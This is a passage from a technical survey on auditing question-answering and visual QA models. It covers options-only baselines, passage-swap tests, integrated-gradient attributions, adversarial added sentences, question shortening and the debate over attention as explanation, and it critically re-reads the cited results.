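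A model could pass the first two checks with a justification made up after it had chosen an answer. The third check is more demanding, but its cue, "banana", is obvious, and a model might not mention a subtler one, such as the style of an option. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces only as "soft evidence". They also cannot rule out that the questions were in the models' training data, although none of the guesses matched a real question word for word.

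### Whether multiple-choice scores are still informative

Chandak and colleagues take a much harsher view of options-only scores. They argue that multiple choice tests whether a model can separate a correct answer from incorrect ones, which is easier than producing the answer, and that differences between the options can make the question unnecessary. Their trained model found such differences in several recent benchmarks:

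| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (no question or image) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Wrong options written by language models may make questions easier to answer from the options alone. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten using GPT-4 Turbo, and its options-only score is much further above chance than MMLU's.

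Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative to multiple choice. The tested model answers without seeing any options, and another model checks its answer against the reference. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how well each method agreed with a reliable automatic check, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26. Most of the multiple-choice errors gave a model credit for a problem it could not solve without the options. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the options were removed, and the ranking of models changed.

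These results are strong evidence that multiple-choice scores overstate how often a model can produce the right answer itself, but weaker evidence that models neglect the question. A model that reads the question can still benefit from the options by making a lucky guess, or by noticing that its first answer is not listed and trying again. Chandak and colleagues observed such second attempts and accept that a model does not necessarily exploit the options when it also has the question.

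Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely only on the answer options. They searched six collections of commonsense questions for pairs that could share the same two options but have different answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with each correct once. A model that uses only the options will choose the same one both times, so it cannot score above 50%. The final set had 820 questions.

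Balepur and Rudinger ranked twelve models on the original questions and on the paired ones. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9. They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to the options. But the ranking would also stay the same if every model relied on the options to a similar extent, so the result is better evidence about how the models compare than about how much any of them used the question. The models also dated from 2023 and early 2024.

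*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate harmless options-only success from harmful success, question by question. It has three strong models choose an answer from the options alone and guess the question. It flags the item only if the models find the correct answer but guess a different question. Given Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the others are hard to recycle. The rule would flag the item in the first case but not in the second.

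GPT-5, which decides whether the guessed question matches the real one, agreed with human judges 82% of the time. The rule flagged 21% of the items in one of the twelve benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues audited. The rule probably misses some shortcuts, because a model that picks the odd one out may also come up with the right question afterwards. When a model does infer the question correctly, the options have still revealed it, so an auditor who wants to know whether a benchmark requires the question should count correct answers from inference as well as from shortcuts.

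### Swapping in another example's passage

To find out whether a model uses the source, an auditor can change the source and see whether the answer changes. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this in their counterfactual attentiveness test. For reading comprehension, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on complete examples and keep those where it gives an answer other than "no answer".
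2. Replace each passage with one from a randomly chosen example, and keep the question.
3. Run the same model again and calculate how often its answer changes.

A model that uses the passage should detect that the swapped-in passage doesn't answer the question. Elazar and colleagues repeated the swap five times per example and checked 50 swapped examples by hand for each dataset. On the three reading comprehension datasets, the original answer was no longer correct in 98–100% of the checked examples. Unlike deleting the passage, swapping it still gives the model an ordinary passage to read.

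The results varied greatly between datasets. MNLI is another natural language inference dataset, where the swap replaces the premise.

| Dataset | Part replaced | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Passage | 97.6–99.5% |
| DuoRC (film plots) | Passage | 96.5–98.2% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | Passage | 98.9–99.7% |
| MNLI | Premise | 46.9–81.8% |
| VQA v2 | Image | 63.6–65.1% |
| VQA v2 | Question | 89.3–89.6% |

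BERT and similar models were almost certain to do well on the reading comprehension test, because they answer by marking a span of the passage, and a random passage rarely contains the original answer. The T5 results are more informative, because T5 writes its answers and could repeat the original one from memory. Given a random passage, the T5 models changed between 96.5% and 99.7% of their answers on the three datasets, so they evidently did not answer from the question alone.

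The swapped passages usually concern a different subject, so a model can also pass by noticing that the question and passage share few words, a weakness Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. They found that training T5-large on swapped examples raised its score on the swapped version of MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. After such training, a high score may show only that the model has learned to recognise mismatched pairs. Editing the source by hand, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, is a harder test because the new version still fits the subject.

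On VQA v2, the models changed their answer far more often when the question changed than when the image did. Elazar and colleagues write that the models were more attentive to images, but their figures show the opposite. Some questions have the same correct answer for both images, especially yes/no questions whose answer is "no". This happened in 4 of 25 image swaps in the hand-checked sample, so even a perfect model would change only about 84% of its answers. The models changed 64–65%, which still suggests that they often answered without using the image.

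GPT-3's results on MNLI show that accuracy and attentiveness can move in opposite directions. With no solved examples in the prompt, it scored 53.7% and changed 92.9% of its answers after a swap. With nine, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed only 62.0% of its answers, a drop that an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed. The test leaves out examples that a model labels neutral, so the two figures may cover different examples.

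Elazar and colleagues also trained partial-input baselines to test whether a high score predicts low attentiveness. They concluded that it does not, because reading comprehension models were attentive even though question-only baselines scored up to 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0. But besides the question, these baselines received an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted at a random place, and a phrase that fits the question is easy to spot in such a passage. The same model scored only 89.6% with the real passage. The 98.5% is therefore as poor an estimate of how much the questions reveal about their answers as QANet's very low score was.

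Without the reading comprehension results, the evidence fits better with a link between high baseline scores and full models that ignore part of their input. On MNLI, hypothesis-only models scored up to 61.7%, about 26 points more than always guessing the most common label, and the full models often kept the same answer in the swap test. On two other inference datasets, the hypothesis-only models had smaller leads, and the full models changed at least 97% of their answers in the test. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but a high baseline score is a good reason to run the swap test.

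An average over a whole dataset can hide a weakness on one type of question. NAQANet, for example, tends to give the same answer to a DROP comparison question whatever the passage. An auditor should therefore report the share of changed answers separately for each type. Wei and colleagues' accuracies on EpiQAL with unrelated articles do not show how many individual answers changed, which the attentiveness test would measure.

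## Finding the question words a model relies on

A blind run can show that a model answers from the question, but not which words it uses. Knowing the words helps an auditor test the shortcut. If a visual model seems to use only the opening "What colour", for example, the auditor can change the rest of the question and see whether the answer changes.

Attribution is one way to find the words a model relies on. It scores each word in the question by how much it contributed to the model's answer. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) computed attributions for three question-answering models, one each for images, tables and passages. They then altered the questions to check whether the models depended on the high-scoring words.

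### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method is to delete one word at a time and measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls. But when the answer depends on two words in combination, this method counts their joint effect twice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoids the double counting.

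A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, so a computer can change a question gradually. The method starts from a reference input that carries no information and moves in a straight line to the real one. Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the reference and left the image, table or passage in place. At each point on the line, the method measures the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the answer changes when one of the numbers changes slightly:

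attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the probability of the answer, x is the real question, x′ is the empty question, and α runs from 0 at the empty question to 1 at the real one. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers that represent it.

As an invented example, suppose a model answers "very" to a question that contains the words "how", "symmetrical" and "bricks". Let h, s and b equal 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is missing, and let the probability of "very" be:

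F = 0.1 + 0.5h + 0.3hb

The probability is 0.1 for the empty question and 0.9 for the complete one. Along the straight line, h, s and b all equal α. The gradient for "how" is 0.5 + 0.3α, which averages 0.65. For "bricks" it is 0.3α, which averages 0.15. The formula does not contain s, so the gradient for "symmetrical" is zero.

| Word | Integrated gradients | Fall in probability when deleted |
|---|---|---|
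| how | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| bricks | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| symmetrical | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The integrated gradients add up to 0.80, exactly the change in the probability of "very" between the empty and the complete question. Deleting words one at a time gives a total of 1.10, which is too high. The other 0.1 of the final 0.9 probability isn't due to any word, because the model already gave "very" that probability when the question was empty.

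Measuring the gradient only at the real question is quicker but can miss important words. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input caused the whole rise. In practice, the method adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. If the sum of the attributions does not roughly match the change in probability, more points are needed.

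Other reasonable methods divide the credit differently. If a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while a method from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. They also argue that theirs is the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples, and supplies corrected conditions. Attributions are therefore best treated as hypotheses, which an auditor can test by changing the question.

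### Visual questions that keep their answers

Mudrakarta and colleagues examined a visual network that chose from 3,000 common answers and got 61.1% of the VQA validation questions right. The network correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". The attributions showed that it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". It still answered "very" when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

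This is overstability, which means keeping the same answer even when a change to the question should change it. To measure how far the network depended on a few words, Mudrakarta and colleagues counted how often each word had the highest attribution in a question. They then deleted every word except those with the highest counts. With only the word "color" left, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy.

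That result is less surprising given that the network kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no words at all. The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses such words to determine the type of answer, then selects from the few answers of that type that suit the image.

They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". The network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. They had picked nouns with consistently low attribution, so other nouns might have changed more answers. On yes/no questions, a network that guessed would also repeat its answer about half the time. Even so, a network that used the subject properly should have changed far more of its answers.

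Finally, they put phrases in front of the questions that should make no difference to the answer:

| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |

The first three phrases contain words with high attribution, and each of them cut the network's accuracy nearly in half. Only 19% of the questions still got a correct answer with every one of the three phrases. The other phrases contain words with low attribution, and 46.9% of the questions still got a correct answer with every one of those. The attributions correctly predicted which phrases would reduce accuracy the most, which is good evidence that they identify words the network uses.

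Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, shows a visual model switching its answer from "yellow" to "1" because of the word "many", which may have prompted it to answer with a number. This fault is the opposite of overstability, since the answer changes when it should stay the same.

### When the question is missing instead of the image

The 44.3% result comes from giving the network the image without the question, the reverse of a question-only test. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the network relies largely on the image. But 44.3% of 61.1% is only about 27%, and always answering "yes" scored 29.66% in the original VQA experiments, on a slightly different portion of the data, so the network may just have given common answers. The result shows that it could answer those questions correctly without their words, but not that it used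 the image to do so.

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) found that the same network can underuse both the question and the image. They tested three networks by cutting off the second half of each question. They also measured how often the predicted answer stayed the same across images, using 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images.

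| Network | Full accuracy | Same answer from half the question | Accuracy kept with half the question | Questions with one answer for at least half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 54% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| With attention | 57% | 49% | 74% | 42% |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60% | 45% | 67% | 40% |

A network can show both faults if it infers the type of answer from the question's opening words and then picks a likely answer of that type. Asked the colour of an umbrella in a picture dominated by a red bus, it may answer "red" because red is prominent, and it would give the same answer for a bicycle. Without the picture, it would answer "white" because white is common. It uses only a little of the question and the image, and either part alone is often enough.

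The scores for the question alone and the image alone can overlap. In the original VQA experiments, they added up to more than the score for both together, because a model can answer many of the questions from either one. A model that ignores most of the question therefore may not be making good use of the image.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that adding the question to an image changed about 40% more answers than adding the image to a question. Overall, their networks depended more on the question than on the image, even though they often ignored the second half of the question. Repeating an answer across images was sometimes correct, because people in this dataset asked some questions, such as "What covers the ground?", only when snow covered it.

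### Right answers from the order of a table's rows

Mudrakarta and colleagues examined Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about Wikipedia tables by choosing a program of four operations and the columns to apply them to. It answered 33.5% of the validation questions correctly.

One question asked which nation earned the most gold medals. The network's program left out the last row, took the first of the remaining rows and printed the nation. This gave the right answer only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. The attributions for its choice of the operation "first" were:

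| Input | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Feature marking columns that match the question | 1.96 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| most | −0.62 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| which | −0.21 |
| Everything else | −0.19 |
| Total | 0.99 |

The total of 0.99 means that the question raised the probability of "first" from almost 0 to almost 1. The word "gold" counted in favour of "first" and "most" counted against it, although a person would expect "most" to decide the operation. With an empty question, the network had selected "max", which compares the values in a column. The full question moved it to "first", which works only if the table is already sorted.

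Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the network on altered versions of the tables to estimate how often such accidents had helped it. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, so nearly a third of its correct answers had depended on features such as row order. Someone who saw only the original score would have concluded that the network was finding the largest value.

Neural Programmer kept more than half of its accuracy with five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a symbol that marks a match between the question and the table. However, the network still received the feature that marks matching columns, which the system calculates from the whole question, so it had more information about the question than these five items provide.

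When the model was given no question, 36.9% of the operations it chose were the same as with the full question. Some of that agreement is unavoidable because many programs end by printing a result.

Phrases such as "in not many words" lowered accuracy even more here than on images. Mudrakarta and colleagues placed four of them before or after the questions, and the model answered only 3.3% of the questions correctly in every version, compared with 27.1% for phrases made of unimportant words. Deleting minor words, which people often leave out when they type a search, also caused errors. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", "at" triggered one of the operations, and deleting it led to a wrong answer.

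### Added sentences that mislead reading comprehension models

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested overstability by changing the passage instead of the question. They added a sentence to each SQuAD paragraph that resembled an answer to the question but was about something else. They made the sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
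2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that really answers the question.

The full test added whichever approved sentence gave the model its worst answer. This lowered the average score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4 F1. Adding one approved sentence chosen at random lowered it to about 47. In 96.6% of the errors that Jia and Liang analysed, the model took its answer from the added sentence.

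People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the full test, but part of that drop occurs because the test counts only the worst of several attempts, and people make occasional mistakes. With one random sentence, they scored 89.2.

Jia and Liang conclude that the models could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Partial-input baselines miss this kind of overlap. In another version of the test, an automatic search assembled ten-word strings of gibberish, partly from the question's own words, and the average score for four models fell to 6.7 F1.

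Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict which added sentences would mislead QANet, a span-selecting model. For a question about whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, QANet gave the word "Super" little weight, and an added sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled it. For a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" had high attribution, and an added sentence about New Zealand did not mislead the model until Mudrakarta and colleagues put "Australia" back into the sentence.

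They then examined 1,000 cases in which QANet had originally answered correctly. The added sentence misled the model 60% of the time when it contained a noun or adjective with high attribution, and 37% of the time when it did not.

Attributions evidently have some predictive value, but word overlap may explain part of the difference, because a sentence that lacks an important word also tends to share fewer words with the question. Jia and Liang found that models resisted the added sentences more often when the question was short, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves little overlap. Comparing sentences that share the same number of words with the question would show how much the attributions add.

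### Shortening the question

An auditor can also look for words a model ignores without computing gradients. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) gave trained models only the first few words of each question in twelve datasets. Some of their results are below, as F1 scores for the first three datasets and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | Full question | First 4 words | First 2 | First 1 | Guessing |
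|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 | – |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 | – |
| WikiHop | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | – |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 25 |
| MCScript | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 50 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 25 |

One SQuAD question is about when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer. WikiHop's questions are database entries, such as "country of citizenship" followed by a person's name. The model hardly used the name, and the phrase before it gives the type of answer.

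The multiple-choice scores barely fell, but these models were already weak. On MCTest, the model scored only nine points above chance with the full question and slightly higher with one word of it. It had apparently not learned to use the rest of the question, so its scores are poor evidence about whether a better model would need it.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important word from a question, recalculated the importance of the others and repeated this for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They estimated importance with gradients to save time, but measuring it by deleting each word in turn selected the same words. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

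SQuAD questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words and VQA questions to 2.30. People who saw the shortened SQuAD questions with the passages scored 31.72 F1, compared with 80.58 for the full questions.

In another example, the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gives a different place for each team. "Broncos" was the first word removed. The question then no longer specified a team, but the model remained confident in the Broncos' location.

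Feng and colleagues attribute such results mainly to overconfidence, because the models had never learned to be uncertain about meaningless questions. The model may therefore not have answered the original question from the word "did". When Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be less certain about shortened questions, the average shortened SQuAD question grew to 4.97 words, while accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, so the length of the remaining question partly reflects overconfidence.

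Feng and colleagues also found that removing one word from a question can abruptly change the importance of another. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least after one such removal. A single set of attributions may not show this dependence between words, which is another reason to test attributions by editing the question.

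Results also change when a model can decline to answer. Halbe tested two models on VizWiz, a set of questions, many of them unanswerable, that blind people asked about their own photographs. One model scored 53% on the full questions and 35.43% on empty ones. It therefore kept 67% of its accuracy, more than Mudrakarta and colleagues' network did, but a model that always answers "unanswerable" also does well on this dataset. When Halbe replaced important words or deleted about half of each question, the response was usually "unanswerable", which is sensible.

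Sen and Saffari compared changes to a question that should alter its answer with changes that should not. For the first kind, they negated the questions in five reading comprehension datasets and scored BERT against the original answers, so a lower score was better. For the second, they inserted a filler word such as "really".

| Dataset | Original question | Filler word | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
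| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 42.0 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 2.0 |

On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, a meaningless word lowered the score slightly more than a negation did. The meaning of the negation evidently had little effect on the model's answers. Most negated training questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, so the model had probably learned to abstain when a question contained a negation, which would explain why that dataset looks like an exception.

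Negation is only one way to change a question's meaning. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues describe an automatic search for changes that leave a model's answer the same but raise the probability it assigns to that answer.

### Whether large models still ignore changed words

*LastingBench* (2025) reports the most direct recent test. GPT-4o rewrote questions so that they contradicted the originals, and eight models answered the rewritten questions using the unchanged passages. The models could reply "I don't know". The table gives the share of HotpotQA questions on which each model returned the original answer, along with its accuracy on the original questions.

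| Model | Original question, no passage | Original question with passage | Original answer to the contradictory question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 65% | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 27% | 57% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 64% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 71% | 13% |

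On MultifieldQA, which uses single documents, the range was 2–20%, with GPT-4o at 2%. Some repeated answers may be correct, since the answer to two contradictory yes/no questions can be "no" both times if the questions assume something false. But for Claude 3 Haiku, the repeated answers amount to two thirds of its original accuracy, which is too many to dismiss easily.

*LastingBench* attributes the repeated answers to memorisation, but the table gives little support for this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered the most questions without the passage, so they presumably remembered the most, yet they repeated the fewest answers. Overstability would explain the results at least as well, because a model that overlooks the changed word can find the old answer in the passage without having memorised it.

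*PARC* (2025) found that vision-language models also coped better with rewordings than with changes that altered the expected answer. Replacing words with their opposites was among the most confusing changes. These results do not show how often the models gave the same answer after a change.

*Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) ran a test similar to the one with neutral phrases. It added irrelevant details to questions and found that accuracy fell in most cases for three models.

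Other recent work rewords a question without changing its meaning and checks whether the model's answer changes. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) rephrases or translates questions about images, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewords 100 exam questions and tests six models on them. Such tests can expose memorisation or sensitivity to wording, but a model could pass them while ignoring most of the question.

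No published test seems to have repeated Mudrakarta and colleagues' word deletions and subject replacements on the strongest models of 2026. The models in *LastingBench* are much weaker, and the two that did best on the original questions also repeated the fewest answers, so current models may repeat even fewer.

### Repeating the test on a current model

An auditor can run a version of these tests on any current model:

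1. Ask each complete question several times, with the source, and keep the questions that the model always answers correctly.
2. Remove the question but keep the source and any answer options. Compare the score with that of the best constant answer.
3. Rank the question words. With an open model, use integrated gradients and check that they add up to the change in probability. With a closed one, delete one word at a time and record how often the answer changes.
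4. Replace one important word so that the source supports a different answer, and have a person check the new answer. In the Super Bowl question, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" changes the correct location.
5. Write a second version of each question that changes the wording but not the meaning.
6. Report how often the model repeats its original answer in each version.

A model that uses the question should rarely repeat its answer when an edit changes the question's meaning, but should nearly always repeat it after a harmless rewording. The auditor needs to measure both rates, because a model that changed its answer after every edit would do well on the first alone. It also helps to replace some words with low attribution, since the model is most likely to overlook those.

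When a model reasons before it answers, the question influences the reasoning, which then influences the answer, so attributions calculated only for the final answer may miss much of a word's effect. Results from shortened questions are also harder to interpret. Balepur and colleagues found that such models can sometimes work out a missing question from the answer options. Replacing a word avoids this problem because the model still has a complete question with a definite answer.

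## What concentrated attention shows and where it comes from

Many neural networks calculate attention weights, numbers that set how much each input position contributes to the next computation. Researchers often display them as a heat map over the words. If most of the weight in a question falls on "how" and "many", the model may be using a shortcut and ignoring the other words, but the weights alone don't prove it.

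That conclusion assumes that the attention weights show which words the answer depended on, and that relying on a few words is a fault. Several experiments in 2019 called the first assumption into question. The second is sometimes wrong because a few words can be all that matter. Even a careful reader needs little more than "clock tower" to answer "Is there a clock tower in the picture?"

### How attention weights work

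An attention layer gives each word a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and combines the words' representations in those proportions:

weight of word i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ × representationᵢ

In this invented example, each word's representation is a single number for how strongly the word supports the answer "2", whereas a real network uses a long list of numbers.

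| Word | Score | Attention weight | Support for "2" | Weight × support | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 | +0.71 |
| many | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| cars | 0 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 0.27 | −0.25 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.46 | |

"How" gets two thirds of the attention, but "cars" contributes more than half of the output. Deleting "how" raises the output, which measures support for the answer "2", from 0.46 to 1.17, because the other two words then share its attention. Yet a heat map of the attention would make "how" look like the main reason for that answer.

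An attribution measures a word's positive or negative effect on one particular answer, whereas attention weights are never negative and are not specific to any answer. Most networks also mix information between words before the attention layer, so the representation at "many" may already contain information about "cars". A high weight on "many" therefore does not necessarily mean that the model used only that word.

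### Whether attention explains an answer

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compares attention weights with other measures of importance. Its main model is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions before the attention layer. In the question answering tests, the weights applied to passage words, so the results are only indirect evidence about question words.

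They ranked the words by attention, by gradient and by how much deleting each word changed the output. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Dataset | Recurrent network, attention and gradient | Recurrent network, attention and deletion | Simple network, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI task 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
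| bAbI task 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI task 3 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The simple network processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its much higher agreement suggests that mixing information between words is a large part of the problem. However, it also answered the questions much less accurately than the recurrent network.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long passage contains many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking could lower the agreement. But on most datasets, gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, which noise alone would not explain.

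Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the most heavily weighted items determine a model's decision. In trained text classifiers, they set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the others. In 84–90% of the test documents, removing neither the top item nor a random one changed the decision. This may be partly because several sentences in a document often point to the same category.

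They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. Ranking the items by gradient usually required fewer removals than ranking them by attention. In every model that mixed information between words, this happened at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models that did not, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the test on an ordinary recurrent network and also found that items with low attention mattered to the decision.

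Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights in their trained networks and left everything else the same. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive in both cases. They argued that a heat map cannot identify the word responsible if a very different map would produce the same answer.

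In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the weak correlations convincing but objected to this last argument. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each example, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce them. An explanation can also be valid without being the only one. The evidence was weaker still for question answering, because shuffling the weights had a clearer effect on the CNN questions, and in the printed question answering examples the new weights had moved to another occurrence of the correct word.

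Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete model to imitate the original's outputs while using different attention weights. The model succeeded on four text classification datasets, although its weights usually differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each model's weights to guide a simpler network that processed every word separately. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

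| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitation model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than those the simple network learned itself, and on three of the four datasets they were much more useful than the imitation's weights. Trained attention evidently contains information about which words matter for a task. But weights that help another model do not necessarily show why the original model gave a particular answer, which an auditor needs to know.

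*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training such imitations for question answering and natural language inference failed to produce different attention weights. Attention may be harder to replace in these tasks, or the training method may not suit them.

### Checking an attention map

These results make an attention map a reasonable source of hypotheses but poor evidence of a shortcut by itself. An auditor can make it more useful with five checks:

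1. Train the same network with equal weights on all words. If it does about as well, disregard the map. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that this cost less than one point of F1 on two news datasets, but about seven on the diabetes data.
2. Retrain the network from several random starting points, and keep only the words that receive high weights each time.
3. Compare the attention weights with attributions.
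4. Delete or replace words with high weights, then do the same with low-weight words, and compare how often the answer changes.
5. Change a low-weight word so that the source supports a different answer. If the model repeats its original answer, it is ignoring a word that it should use.

The last check matters most because it tests the shortcut directly. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that a visual network kept more than half its accuracy with only the word "color". They used attributions and deletions, so the dispute over attention does not affect their finding.

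Retraining a large language model is usually impractical. These models also have many attention layers. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first position in the text often acts as an "attention sink", which attracts attention but has little direct effect on the output. High attention there therefore does not show that the first word determined the answer. The 2019 experiments used much smaller networks, and Serrano and Smith warned that other forms of attention might behave differently.

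### Comparing model attention with human attention

Another way to judge an attention map is to compare it with the parts of the image that people find useful. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered from the partly sharpened images and scored 78.7%, close to the 80.0% scored with the original images, so the sharpened regions contained most of the necessary information.

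Das and colleagues divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the squares by attention and compared the rankings:

| Compared with human maps | Correlation, all maps | Correlation, maps not focused on the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Hierarchical attention network, best version | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Model of where people look without a question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
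| Another person's map | 0.62 | – |

The second column leaves out the human maps that correlated positively with a map of the image's centre. With those maps included, the general model of where people look matched people much better than the question answering networks did, because it favoured the centre. Without them, both networks did better than the general model, though their agreement with people was still very low.

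This is good evidence that the networks' attention differed from people's, but weak evidence that the networks used shortcuts. A network could use a relevant part of the image that people did not sharpen, or place high attention on a region that barely affected its answer. People may also have sharpened irrelevant regions, as *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) points out. Because the comparison covers only image regions, it does not show which question words the networks used.

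### Signs of source use inside a model

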